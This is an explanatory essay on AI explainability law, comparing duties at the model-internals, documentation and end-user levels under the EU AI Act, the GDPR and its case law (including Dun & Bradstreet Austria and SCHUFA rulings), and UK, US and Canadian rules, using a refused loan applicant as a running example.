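# Which level explainability requirements for AI systems should target: model internals, documentation or end users

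## What is an explainability requirement, and at which levels can it be set?

An explainability requirement is a legal or policy duty to make an AI system's workings or decisions understandable to a named audience. Such duties appear in the European Union's AI Act, data protection law, consumer credit law and the voluntary guidance of standards bodies. They vary widely in what they require and who must comply. Some apply to the mathematics inside the system, some to the records its developer keeps, and some to what a bank or hospital tells the person whose case it has decided.

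Suppose a bank refuses a loan after a scoring system gives the application a low score and a loan officer agrees with it. A law could require three different things: an account of how the system computed that score, a record of how the developer built and tested the system (including the cases where it performs badly), or a reason that the bank gives the applicant. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes a typical mortgage refusal letter, which cites a low credit score, high debt relative to income and collateral worth too little. The applicant cannot learn from this letter how the system weighed the three factors, and a regulator cannot learn from it whether anyone tested the system on similar applicants.

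### Three levels

A lawmaker can therefore set the duty at three levels. At the internals level, it concerns what happens inside the model. A developer can meet it by using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a trained person to follow from input to output, or by analysing an opaque model with research tools. At the documentation level, developers must record how they built and tested the system and what its limits are, and must let others audit the record. At the end-user level, somebody must give explanations to the people who work with the system or are affected by its output.

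Other published categories fit these levels fairly well. Debevoise distinguishes five kinds of explainability. Model explainability (the mechanisms that produced one output) belongs to the internals level. Process, design and data explainability belong mostly to documentation. Rationale explainability (the main factors behind a decision) belongs to the end-user level, and is what the refused applicant gets in the letter. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), makes a coarser split between process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governed the system's design and use, and outcome-based explanations, which cover a particular decision.

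The ICO's two kinds of explanation don't match these levels exactly, because it wants organisations to consider giving both kinds to the individual. The level of a requirement depends on the duty it imposes, so the same information can appear at more than one level. For example, a bank might send applicants a summary of the bias tests that it keeps mainly for auditors. The information would come from the documentation, but the duty to send it would be at the end-user level.

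### Why a large model cannot be read like a rulebook

The internals level makes little sense without some idea of what is in there. In an ordinary lending program, a person writes the rules: refuse if income falls below such a figure. With a machine-learning model nobody writes them. Developers choose a general mathematical form containing adjustable numbers, known as parameters or weights, and a computer tunes those numbers until the outputs fit past examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid. A very simple credit model might have this form:

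score = w₁ × income + w₂ × existing debt + w₃ × years in current job + b

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights, b is a constant, and the bank refuses anyone whose score falls below a cutoff. A trained person can read this model directly. If w₂ is negative, debt lowers the applicant's score, and the size of w₂ shows by how much for each extra euro. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes models of roughly this kind and single decision trees as ones people can readily interpret.

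Models quickly become harder to read as they grow. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a bank's fraud-detection system that combines 250 decision trees and uses 87 facts about each transaction. Anyone can follow a single tree, which reaches an end point after at most six yes-or-no questions. But the system's output is the sum of contributions from all 250 trees. Each tree can have up to 64 end points, so the whole system could have up to 16,000 rules that only take effect in combination. Someone could read every rule and still be unable to say what the system does in general.

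Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of weights. CERRE point out that the values of those weights specify the model completely, but knowing them does very little to help a person understand it. ISO/IEC (2025) similarly note, in a March draft of their specification on explainability, that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually considered intelligible. A single weight does not usually stand for a concept such as "debt" or "income". Each weight helps produce a huge range of outputs, and its contribution depends on the other weights.

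An engineer with full access to a language model can record every arithmetic step and switch off the random choice between likely next words. Debevoise therefore seems mistaken in arguing that language models are hard to explain partly because their outputs are probabilistic and can't be traced step by step. But the trace consists of billions of unlabelled multiplications and additions, so a duty to disclose the weights could produce complete disclosure and almost no understanding.

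### Who owes the explanation, and who receives it

The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines the two roles that matter most. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells the scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own use is both. The Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" categories of system, such as credit scoring. CERRE adds that a deployer can become a provider, for instance by putting its own trademark on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it.

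This division matters for explanations because each side knows different things. The software company knows what data it trained the model on and which tests the model did badly on. The bank has the applicant's file and sees the odd results first. Each needs information from the other before it can explain much to anybody.

Two kinds of individual are also involved. The operator is the person who works with the system's output, such as a loan officer or a doctor. (The Act uses "operator" in a different sense, to cover providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain.) The affected person, here the applicant, is the subject of a decision made with the system's help. A European Parliament draft of the Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined "affected person". The list of definitions adopted in 2024 does not define the phrase, although it appears there.

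Policy documents often group the loan officer and the applicant together as "end users", or use the phrase for one of them without specifying which. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design*, a paper on medical AI, calls clinicians the end users and puts patients in a separate group, those impacted. CERRE use "end users" for workers whose employer runs a high-risk system in the workplace, and these workers are closer to the patient's position than to the clinician's. A rule that only requires an explanation for "the end user" could therefore mean either the person using the system or the person affected by it.

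A loan officer and an applicant need different explanations. The officer reviews many applications and has to judge when to overrule the score, so it helps to know which inputs drove the score and for which kinds of applicant the system tends to be wrong. The applicant sees one decision, has nothing to compare it with, and mostly wants to know whether the bank had the facts right and what would change the decision. A chart of how much each input contributed to the score might be adequate for the officer but not help the applicant. It might not help the officer either. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports that one of the eight experts interviewed about the AI Act said common tools for producing such numbers are too technical for most end users. The ICO adds that staff often have to pass the explanation on. An officer who doesn't understand the score probably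 can't explain it well to the applicant.

Besides these two, auditors, regulators and engineers also need explanations. In the fraud-detection case, compliance officers want tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct any decision to block a payment. Analysts want a short account of the factors in a flagged transaction so that they can override the system quickly and correctly. Technical staff want tools for tracking down clusters of false alarms, and care most about whether an explanation is accurate. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* calls these requirements "partially competing". For example, a log complete enough for an auditor is too detailed for an analyst who has to decide quickly.

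One way to handle this is to grade transparency separately for each audience. *IEEE P7001*, a proposed engineering standard, scores a system from 0 to 5 for each of five stakeholder groups, so a machine could score well for accident investigators and badly for its everyday users. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends another approach, which is to draw up a system's explainability requirements by consulting representative samples of everyone who will depend on it. In earlier work, the same researchers presented 16 people with scenarios from nuclear sites and asked what they would want to know. According to *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, neither a transparent model nor a plausible after-the-fact explanation automatically gives its recipient what they need.

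### Transparency, interpretability, explainability

The vocabulary is less settled than the roles. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK, and reported no consensus in the standards community on what "explainability" or "interpretability" means. This would matter if, for example, a statute said only that "credit-scoring models must be explainable."

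The meaning of that sentence depends on how explainability is defined. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. Explainability answers "how", while transparency answers "what happened" and interpretability answers "why" and what the output means for the user. Under this definition, the statute leans towards the internals level. In the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, explainability means enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how it came about, in terms easy enough that they can challenge it. This definition places the statute at the end-user level, and a bank that provided only a flawless technical analysis of its model would be in breach. The final version of the international specification (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as a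 property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Under that definition, the statute is incomplete because it doesn't name the audience.

Writers define "interpretability" in nearly opposite ways. Nannini and colleagues define it as the human ability to understand how a system functions, from its inputs to the functions it has learned, while Debevoise defines it as how understandable and helpful an output is to its intended user. A totally opaque system that prints clear, useful sentences is therefore highly interpretable by Debevoise's definition but hardly interpretable by Nannini and colleagues'.

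"Transparency" is the most loosely used of the three terms. Debevoise limit it to telling people that they are dealing with AI. The ISO/IEC draft extends it to communicating any appropriate information about a system to the relevant stakeholders. A recital of the AI Act, quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, makes explainability one part of transparency, alongside traceability and telling affected persons their rights, whereas NIST keep the two separate. NIST's own usage has also changed: NIST (2021), a draft from two years before the framework, tied transparency to whether an output is sufficient for judging compliance, while the framework ties it to "what happened". Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared the Act, then still a proposal, with the research field that builds explanation tools, and found that the two differ fundamentally on what transparency and explainability are. A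 developer could therefore apply the field's methods in good faith and still not provide what the law was meant to require.

ISO/IEC address the confusion over terms by using "explainability" as the umbrella term, whatever label a particular regulation uses, which usefully makes it necessary to specify the audience. In this usage, transparency is the availability of information about a system, and interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand the model from its own structure. Explainability is the broader property that a specified audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour, either by reading the model or by receiving an explanation. Transparency helps with explainability but is not strictly required for it. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* mentions methods that work on any model, some of which need only its inputs and outputs.

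### What the explanation is for

The disagreement over terms is partly a disagreement over purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes three purposes for explaining decisions about people. Contestability concerns whether the decision was wrong, recourse concerns what the person could do to get a different one in future, and justification concerns whether anyone should be using the model for this at all.

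An applicant refused credit may want to contest the decision, or may accept it and want to qualify next time, and an explanation that helps with one aim can be useless for the other. "Your existing debt is too high" is decent advice for next year's application, but it doesn't reveal that the bank counted one debt twice. To find that error, the applicant needs the figures the bank used.

The loan officer's purpose is oversight, or deciding case by case whether to rely on the output. Finding faults or discrimination is a separate purpose that requires examining many decisions together. An applicant can't tell from a single letter whether the system gives women lower scores than men with the same finances, but an auditor with a few thousand scored applications might be able to.

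The remaining purpose is checking that a powerful model is safe. The concern is how a very capable general-purpose model would behave in untested situations, and whether people could detect danger in advance by examining its internal workings. There may be no decision about a particular person to explain. ISO/IEC list safety among developers' reasons for wanting explainability, but in the narrower sense of finding and fixing bugs. NIST comes closer to the concern, observing that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system is secure or accurate, and to keep doing so as the system evolves.

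The choice of level depends on which of these purposes a lawmaker has in mind. ITI's *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022), from a technology trade association, urges policymakers to settle the objective of a transparency rule before writing it. The objectives it suggests range from telling users they are talking to a machine to helping a deployer investigate an incident. The advice is sound, even though the association's members would have to comply with any such rule and so have an interest in narrow ones. One accurate sentence in a letter could satisfy a rule meant to help refused applicants reapply, but the letter wouldn't help someone trying to establish whether a general-purpose model is safe to release.

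## How do current laws divide the duty to explain?

Current laws mostly place the duty to explain at the documentation and end-user levels. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed. For a single credit-scoring system, it creates separate duties to inform regulators, the bank, the loan officer and the refused applicant, and splits them between the company that sells the system and the bank that uses it. Laws in the UK, Canada and the United States impose some of the same duties, but several of these laws would not apply to a refusal in which a loan officer had a real say.

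### Who owes what under the AI Act

Credit scoring counts as high-risk because it appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, alongside recruitment, education and policing. The entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a fraud-detection system can block a customer's payment without coming under the high-risk duties.

The provider must write a technical file before it sells the system and keep the file up to date afterwards. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, part of its online edition of the amended Act, the file must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements and give national authorities the information they need to check this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents under nine headings. These contents include the origin of the training data, the expected accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable sources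 of discrimination, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff.

One item in Annex IV comes close to requiring an explanation of model internals. The provider has to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its different parameters. For a credit formula with three weights, a provider could satisfy this by printing the weights. Printing the weights wouldn't work for a large neural network, and the description of its "general logic" might be only a sentence about predicting default from an applicant's financial history. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that sentence.

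Article 11 gives neither the applicant nor the bank access to the file. An equality body that suspects the system of marking women down can get it, but only through the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices the Act). Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the equality body has to ask that authority, which obtains the file from the provider if necessary. No outside assessor has to read a credit-scoring file before the system goes on sale. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. Smaller providers can also fill in a simplified form. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, explains that the Omnibus extended this concession to firms with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million, which may well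 include many companies that sell scoring software.

The bank receives instructions for use from the provider. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances likely to reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and give the bank information for interpreting that output. These last two requirements apply only "where applicable", so a provider whose system produces only a score might argue that the system has no such ability to describe.

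Article 13 also requires, without that qualification, that the provider design the system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is the rule in the Act most likely to force a provider to change the model itself. However, the test is whether the bank can interpret and use the output, so a provider could probably pass it by adding a post-hoc explanation (one computed after the fact) to a model whose internal workings nobody understands. Good tables of error rates might even be enough.

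Article 14 is about the loan officer. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, notice when they rely on it too much, and override it. Article 26 then requires the bank to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes, Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. This is only notice, not an explanation, but an applicant who doesn't know that a system was involved is unlikely to ask what it did.

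The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on output from an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, which is fairly easy to meet because it depends on their own view of the harm.

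This wording does not require the bank to explain how the system computed the score, and the software company does not have to explain anything to the applicant. The bank could reply that the officer looked at the score and the application form, that a score this low normally leads to refusal, and that the amount of existing debt was the main reason.

Article 86 has three exceptions. It doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supplies. It doesn't apply where other EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, restricts the duty. And it applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. This last exception matters most for loans, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right of access to information about some automated decisions. Enforcement is also weaker because Article 86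 isn't on the Act's list of operator duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so the penalty for ignoring an applicant's request depends largely on each member state's rules.

A bank might instead build its system on a large language model from another company. Article 53 of the Act sets separate documentation duties for providers of such general-purpose models. They must keep a technical file for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, ties the file's contents to the model's size and risk profile. The file covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and training. Providers of openly released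 models are exempt from both duties unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. If the bank uses a model to help it refuse someone a loan, the model's provider does not have to give that person an explanation.

### The new dates, and whether Article 86 already applies

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable. The start date for the duties in Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26 moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring. For systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

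European Union lawmakers said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected that condition and chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing.

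The Omnibus did not change the start date for general-purpose models. Their providers have had to provide documentation since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Article 113 sets a general start date of 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. The Omnibus defers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and most of the provider and deployer duties. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and no exception covers it, so by the Act's wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. A separate online edition of the Act also gives that date for Article 86, and gives December 2027 for Article 13. But the law firms Cooley and Reed Smith don't mention Article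 86 in their summaries of what began in August.

The date matters less than it seems, because it is hard to find a bank that the right currently binds. One problem is the phrase "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Annex III only lists uses. Article 6 makes those uses high-risk, with exceptions for some low-risk systems, and it doesn't apply until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list directly, and that a court can read the list today.

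The second problem is more serious for the applicant. Read literally, the Act doesn't yet require any bank to give an Article 86 explanation. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the Omnibus, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before Chapter III's start date "only if, as from that date", the systems undergo significant changes in design. The Act's definition of "operators" includes deployers such as banks. The start date for credit-scoring systems is December 2027, so every system in use in December 2026 went into service before it and can't yet have met the condition.

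The applicant's best argument is probably based on the recital explaining this rule, which describes it as giving providers time and refers to certification and design. Explaining a decision isn't a matter of product design, so a court might apply the rule only to the provider's duties. But the article refers to the whole Regulation, and courts give a law's articles more weight than its recitals, so the literal reading seems more likely to prevail. None of the Omnibus's recitals mentions Article 86, and lawmakers may not have thought about it.

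The literal reading also means that, after 2027, a bank that kept using an old scoring system without significant design changes might never owe an Article 86 explanation, while a competitor that bought a newer system would. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Before the Omnibus passed, Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* described the treatment of existing systems as a structural gap in the law. The size of the gap will depend partly on what counts as a significant change. Banks regularly refit their scoring models to newer loans, and it is unclear whether refitting would count.

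Loan officers have less support than they would have had under the original timetable. The duty to design for human oversight has moved to 2027, so for now they have only the Act's general rule on AI literacy. That rule used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Omnibus reduced this to a duty to support the development of literacy, and added that firms need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

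### Rules outside the EU

Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. Several other laws apply only when a person has little or no real part in the decision, so what the refused applicant gets would vary by jurisdiction.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's data protection rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, replaced a general restriction on fully automated decisions. Organisations can now make such decisions about significant matters if they provide safeguards, except where the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. People must be told about the decision and be able to respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. These safeguards apply to decisions without meaningful human involvement. The applicant would probably be entitled to them if the loan officer routinely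 agreed with every low score, but not if the officer properly considered the application before agreeing.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the country's protections were not good enough. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. The committee concluded that two failures of transparency make harm more likely. AI systems are opaque, so it isn't clear why they produced their results, and people often don't know that someone is using AI in a way that affects them. The uses the committee heard about included the profiling of prisoners and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

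These failures need different remedies. A short notice telling a worker that a system had flagged them would cost the employer very little. But it would not make the system less opaque, and the employer may not understand the system any better than the worker does. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Articles 22A to 22D illustrate the complaint, since they place duties on the organisation responsible for the decision, and a company that only supplied the software would owe the applicant nothing under them. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, and responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, but the government is free to reject these proposals.

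California's privacy regulator has written similar rules on "automated decisionmaking technology". Rijo reports that businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending. People get a notice beforehand and can later ask about the technology's logic and how the business used its output. But California's privacy statute exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules do not apply to many bank loans. Borrowers refused these loans would mostly have to rely on the reasons that federal credit law requires lenders to give.

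Colorado's SB 26-189 replaces the broader AI law that the state passed in 2024, and also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies more widely than California's rules because it covers technology that materially influences an important decision, even if a person makes the final choice. After an adverse decision, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. Developers must give deployers documentation about the system. In these respects, the law is the closest American counterpart to Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act together, though it is much shorter than the Act.

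Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds only federal institutions, so it covers a visa application but not a bank loan. Institutions must both document a system in an impact assessment, which places it in one of four tiers, and explain its decisions to the people affected, in more detail where the stakes are higher. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, reports that systems from before June 2025 had to meet the latest version of the directive by 24 June 2026. Private lenders are instead subject to various privacy laws, including Quebec's rules on automated decisions. A federal AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and in June 2026 the government confirmed that it would not introduce a replacement.

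California and New York also have laws for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, issue a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to resemble California's law, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The duties in these laws don't depend on a decision about a particular person, and neither law entitles a refused applicant to an explanation.

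| Law | Level | Trigger | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11, 13 and 14 | Documentation, plus end-user (operators) | A provider puts a high-risk system on the market or into service | National authorities, usually the financial supervisor for banks | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | End-user (affected persons) | A deployer uses an Annex III system's output in a decision with significant effects | National authorities | 2 August 2026 by its wording, but probably without practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
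| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation | A provider puts a general-purpose model on the market | AI Office | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | End-user | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Data protection regulator | 5 February 2026 |
| California, automated decision-making rules | End-user | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | State privacy agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
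| Colorado, SB 26-189 | End-user, plus documentation | Technology materially influences an important decision | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Documentation and end-user | A federal institution automates all or part of an administrative decision | Treasury Board | April 2019, with the latest version binding older systems from 24 June 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Documentation | A developer trains a model above 10²⁶ operations | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
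| New York, RAISE Act | Documentation | A large developer trains a model of similar scale | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |

### Does any law reach inside a large model?

None of the laws in the table requires a developer to explain how a large model's internal activity produces its outputs. This may not matter much to a refused applicant, but the omission is more surprising in the California and New York laws on powerful models, which are meant to prevent catastrophic harm. Understanding a model's internals could help greatly with that, yet a developer can comply by publishing its testing procedures and results without having examined them. The proposals for new laws don't obviously go further. The UK committee's main demands concern dangerous uses, responsibility and a regulator.

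Besides the "general logic" item in Annex IV, the EU has one power it could use to ask about model internals. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and it can appoint outside experts to help. The power covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It doesn't cover systems that banks use under financial-services rules, which national supervisors still oversee. Officials decide case by case whether to use the power, so developers have no duty to prepare an account of the mechanism in advance.

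The wording of China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, is closer still. Under Article 19, a provider that regulators are inspecting must, if asked, explain its training data, its labelling rules and the mechanisms of its algorithms. On paper this includes the internals level. The article sets no standard for how deep the explanation must go, so a provider could plausibly answer with a description of the model's architecture and training. If Chinese or European officials pressed for more, a company could explain only as much of the mechanism as its own researchers had worked out.

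## What must a person be told about an automated decision against them?

In the European Union, an organisation that makes an automated decision about someone must explain, in terms the person can follow, how it used their data to reach the result, but it doesn't have to disclose the algorithm. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, whether or not it used a computer to decide. The American duty dates from the 1970s. Lawyers disputed until 2025 whether the European duty existed.

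### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the regulation permits such decisions, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own.

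In a 2016 paper, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed, because lawmakers had left explanation out of the safeguards in Article 22 and a recital could not create the right by itself. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they obtain the data. No decision has been made at that point, so they argued that the phrase could only refer to how the system works in general. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

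The choice between the narrow and broad readings mattered a lot for a refused loan applicant. A bank could satisfy the narrow reading by saying that its system uses income, debts and payment history to predict default. Under the broad reading, it would probably have to explain how those factors led to the refusal.

Credit agencies could also argue that only the bank had made a decision, since agencies such as SCHUFA, Germany's best-known, produce scores but don't lend money. The bank, however, didn't know how the agency had computed the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument, holding that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) describes this as a broad interpretation of Article 22.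 A narrower one would have let agencies avoid the duty whenever somebody at the bank signed the refusal.

### CK and the ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU settled the main dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, pleading trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It supplied nothing further after losing, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, decided that the agency had already complied.

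CK challenged the city in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's minimum list included:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave her on each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. She had good reason to check, because the information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the profile behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

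In February 2022 the Vienna court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) asked the CJEU how much a company must disclose for the information to be "meaningful". It also asked whether the information must let the person contest the decision and verify the company's account, and what should happen if the information includes trade secrets or other people's data.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

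Handing over the algorithm fails this test because the recipient couldn't use it. CK could not have learned from a page of coefficients which fact about her had mattered. The CJEU ruled out a detailed description of every step for the same reason. The company must still explain the decision, however complex the procedure. This is difficult for lenders with opaque models, who have to give a short, true account of a procedure that they may not understand themselves.

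The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This explanation is short and concerns her own data, and she could dispute that data if the agency has the wrong address. The agency could produce the explanation by rerunning the model with altered inputs, without revealing the formula.

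The CJEU said only that a national court *could* accept a statement of how different data would have changed the result, in cases of profiling like CK's. Such a statement describes how the result responds to the inputs, and it is debatable whether that explains the procedure and principles applied. Many such statements may be true of one refusal (a longer tenancy, a different district or a higher age might each have reversed it), and the company would choose which to send. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release, describes the duty slightly more generously than the judgment does. According to the release, people must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and how it used them.

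CK got less help with verification. A different part of Article 15 lets her check that the agency's data about her are correct. The agency must also explain why the favourable score it sent her differed from the profile that led to the refusal. But the CJEU did not give her a right to the other customers' scores, or to anything else that would let her test the explanation. The word "actually" makes a false explanation unlawful, but the person who receives one may have no way of knowing that it is false.

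### Who decides about trade secrets

A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National lawmakers can't settle that balance in advance, so the CJEU found that EU law precluded an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. An official could therefore examine the formula and the comparison scores in private and confirm to the applicant that the explanation was honest, if the official had the skill and time to do so.

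The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, so CK's case went back to Vienna. Austria's Federal Administrative Court soon applied the judgment to a different person's complaint, which dated from 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that on 28 May 2025 the court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation or face enforcement. The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018. The court rejected the agency's plea of trade secrecy because, despite repeated requests, it had neither specified which information was secret nor submitted it for review.

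### Proving that the score decided anything

The right still applies only if there has been a decision, and this requirement has become the main obstacle. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), quashed a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had thought it enough that such scores generally determine what happens to a customer. The higher court required a finding that a specific decision had affected him and that the score had played a decisive part in it.

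German applicants have an easier time. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, summarises a judgment that Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave on 21 October 2026. The court also insists that the score must have led to a real disadvantage. But an applicant only needs to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that an adverse contract decision followed close in time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on this. Several regional courts had demanded more. The presumption seems fair, because only the bank knows how much weight it gave the score.­

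The German judges also went further than the CJEU on what an explanation must contain. SCHUFA had sent the applicant a table of scores, with ratings from "++" to "--" for types of data such as past payment problems. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across enquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA didn't explain why in its letter. Pfitzer reports that, if there was an automated decision, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind the ratings, how it weights the types of data against each other, and obvious oddities such as that range, but it doesn't have to supply the formula. The court sent the case back to Dresden, partly to establish whether the scores had harmed him.

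However, the GDPR does not give the applicant a right to information about whether the scoring model is scientifically sound. He can learn why his score was low but not whether low scores predict default, so regulators and auditors have to check that.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine for automated decisions so far. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. The French regulator, the CNIL, received the original complaint, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) identifies the decisions at issue: with no human involvement, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud and deactivated others temporarily or permanently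 over low customer ratings.

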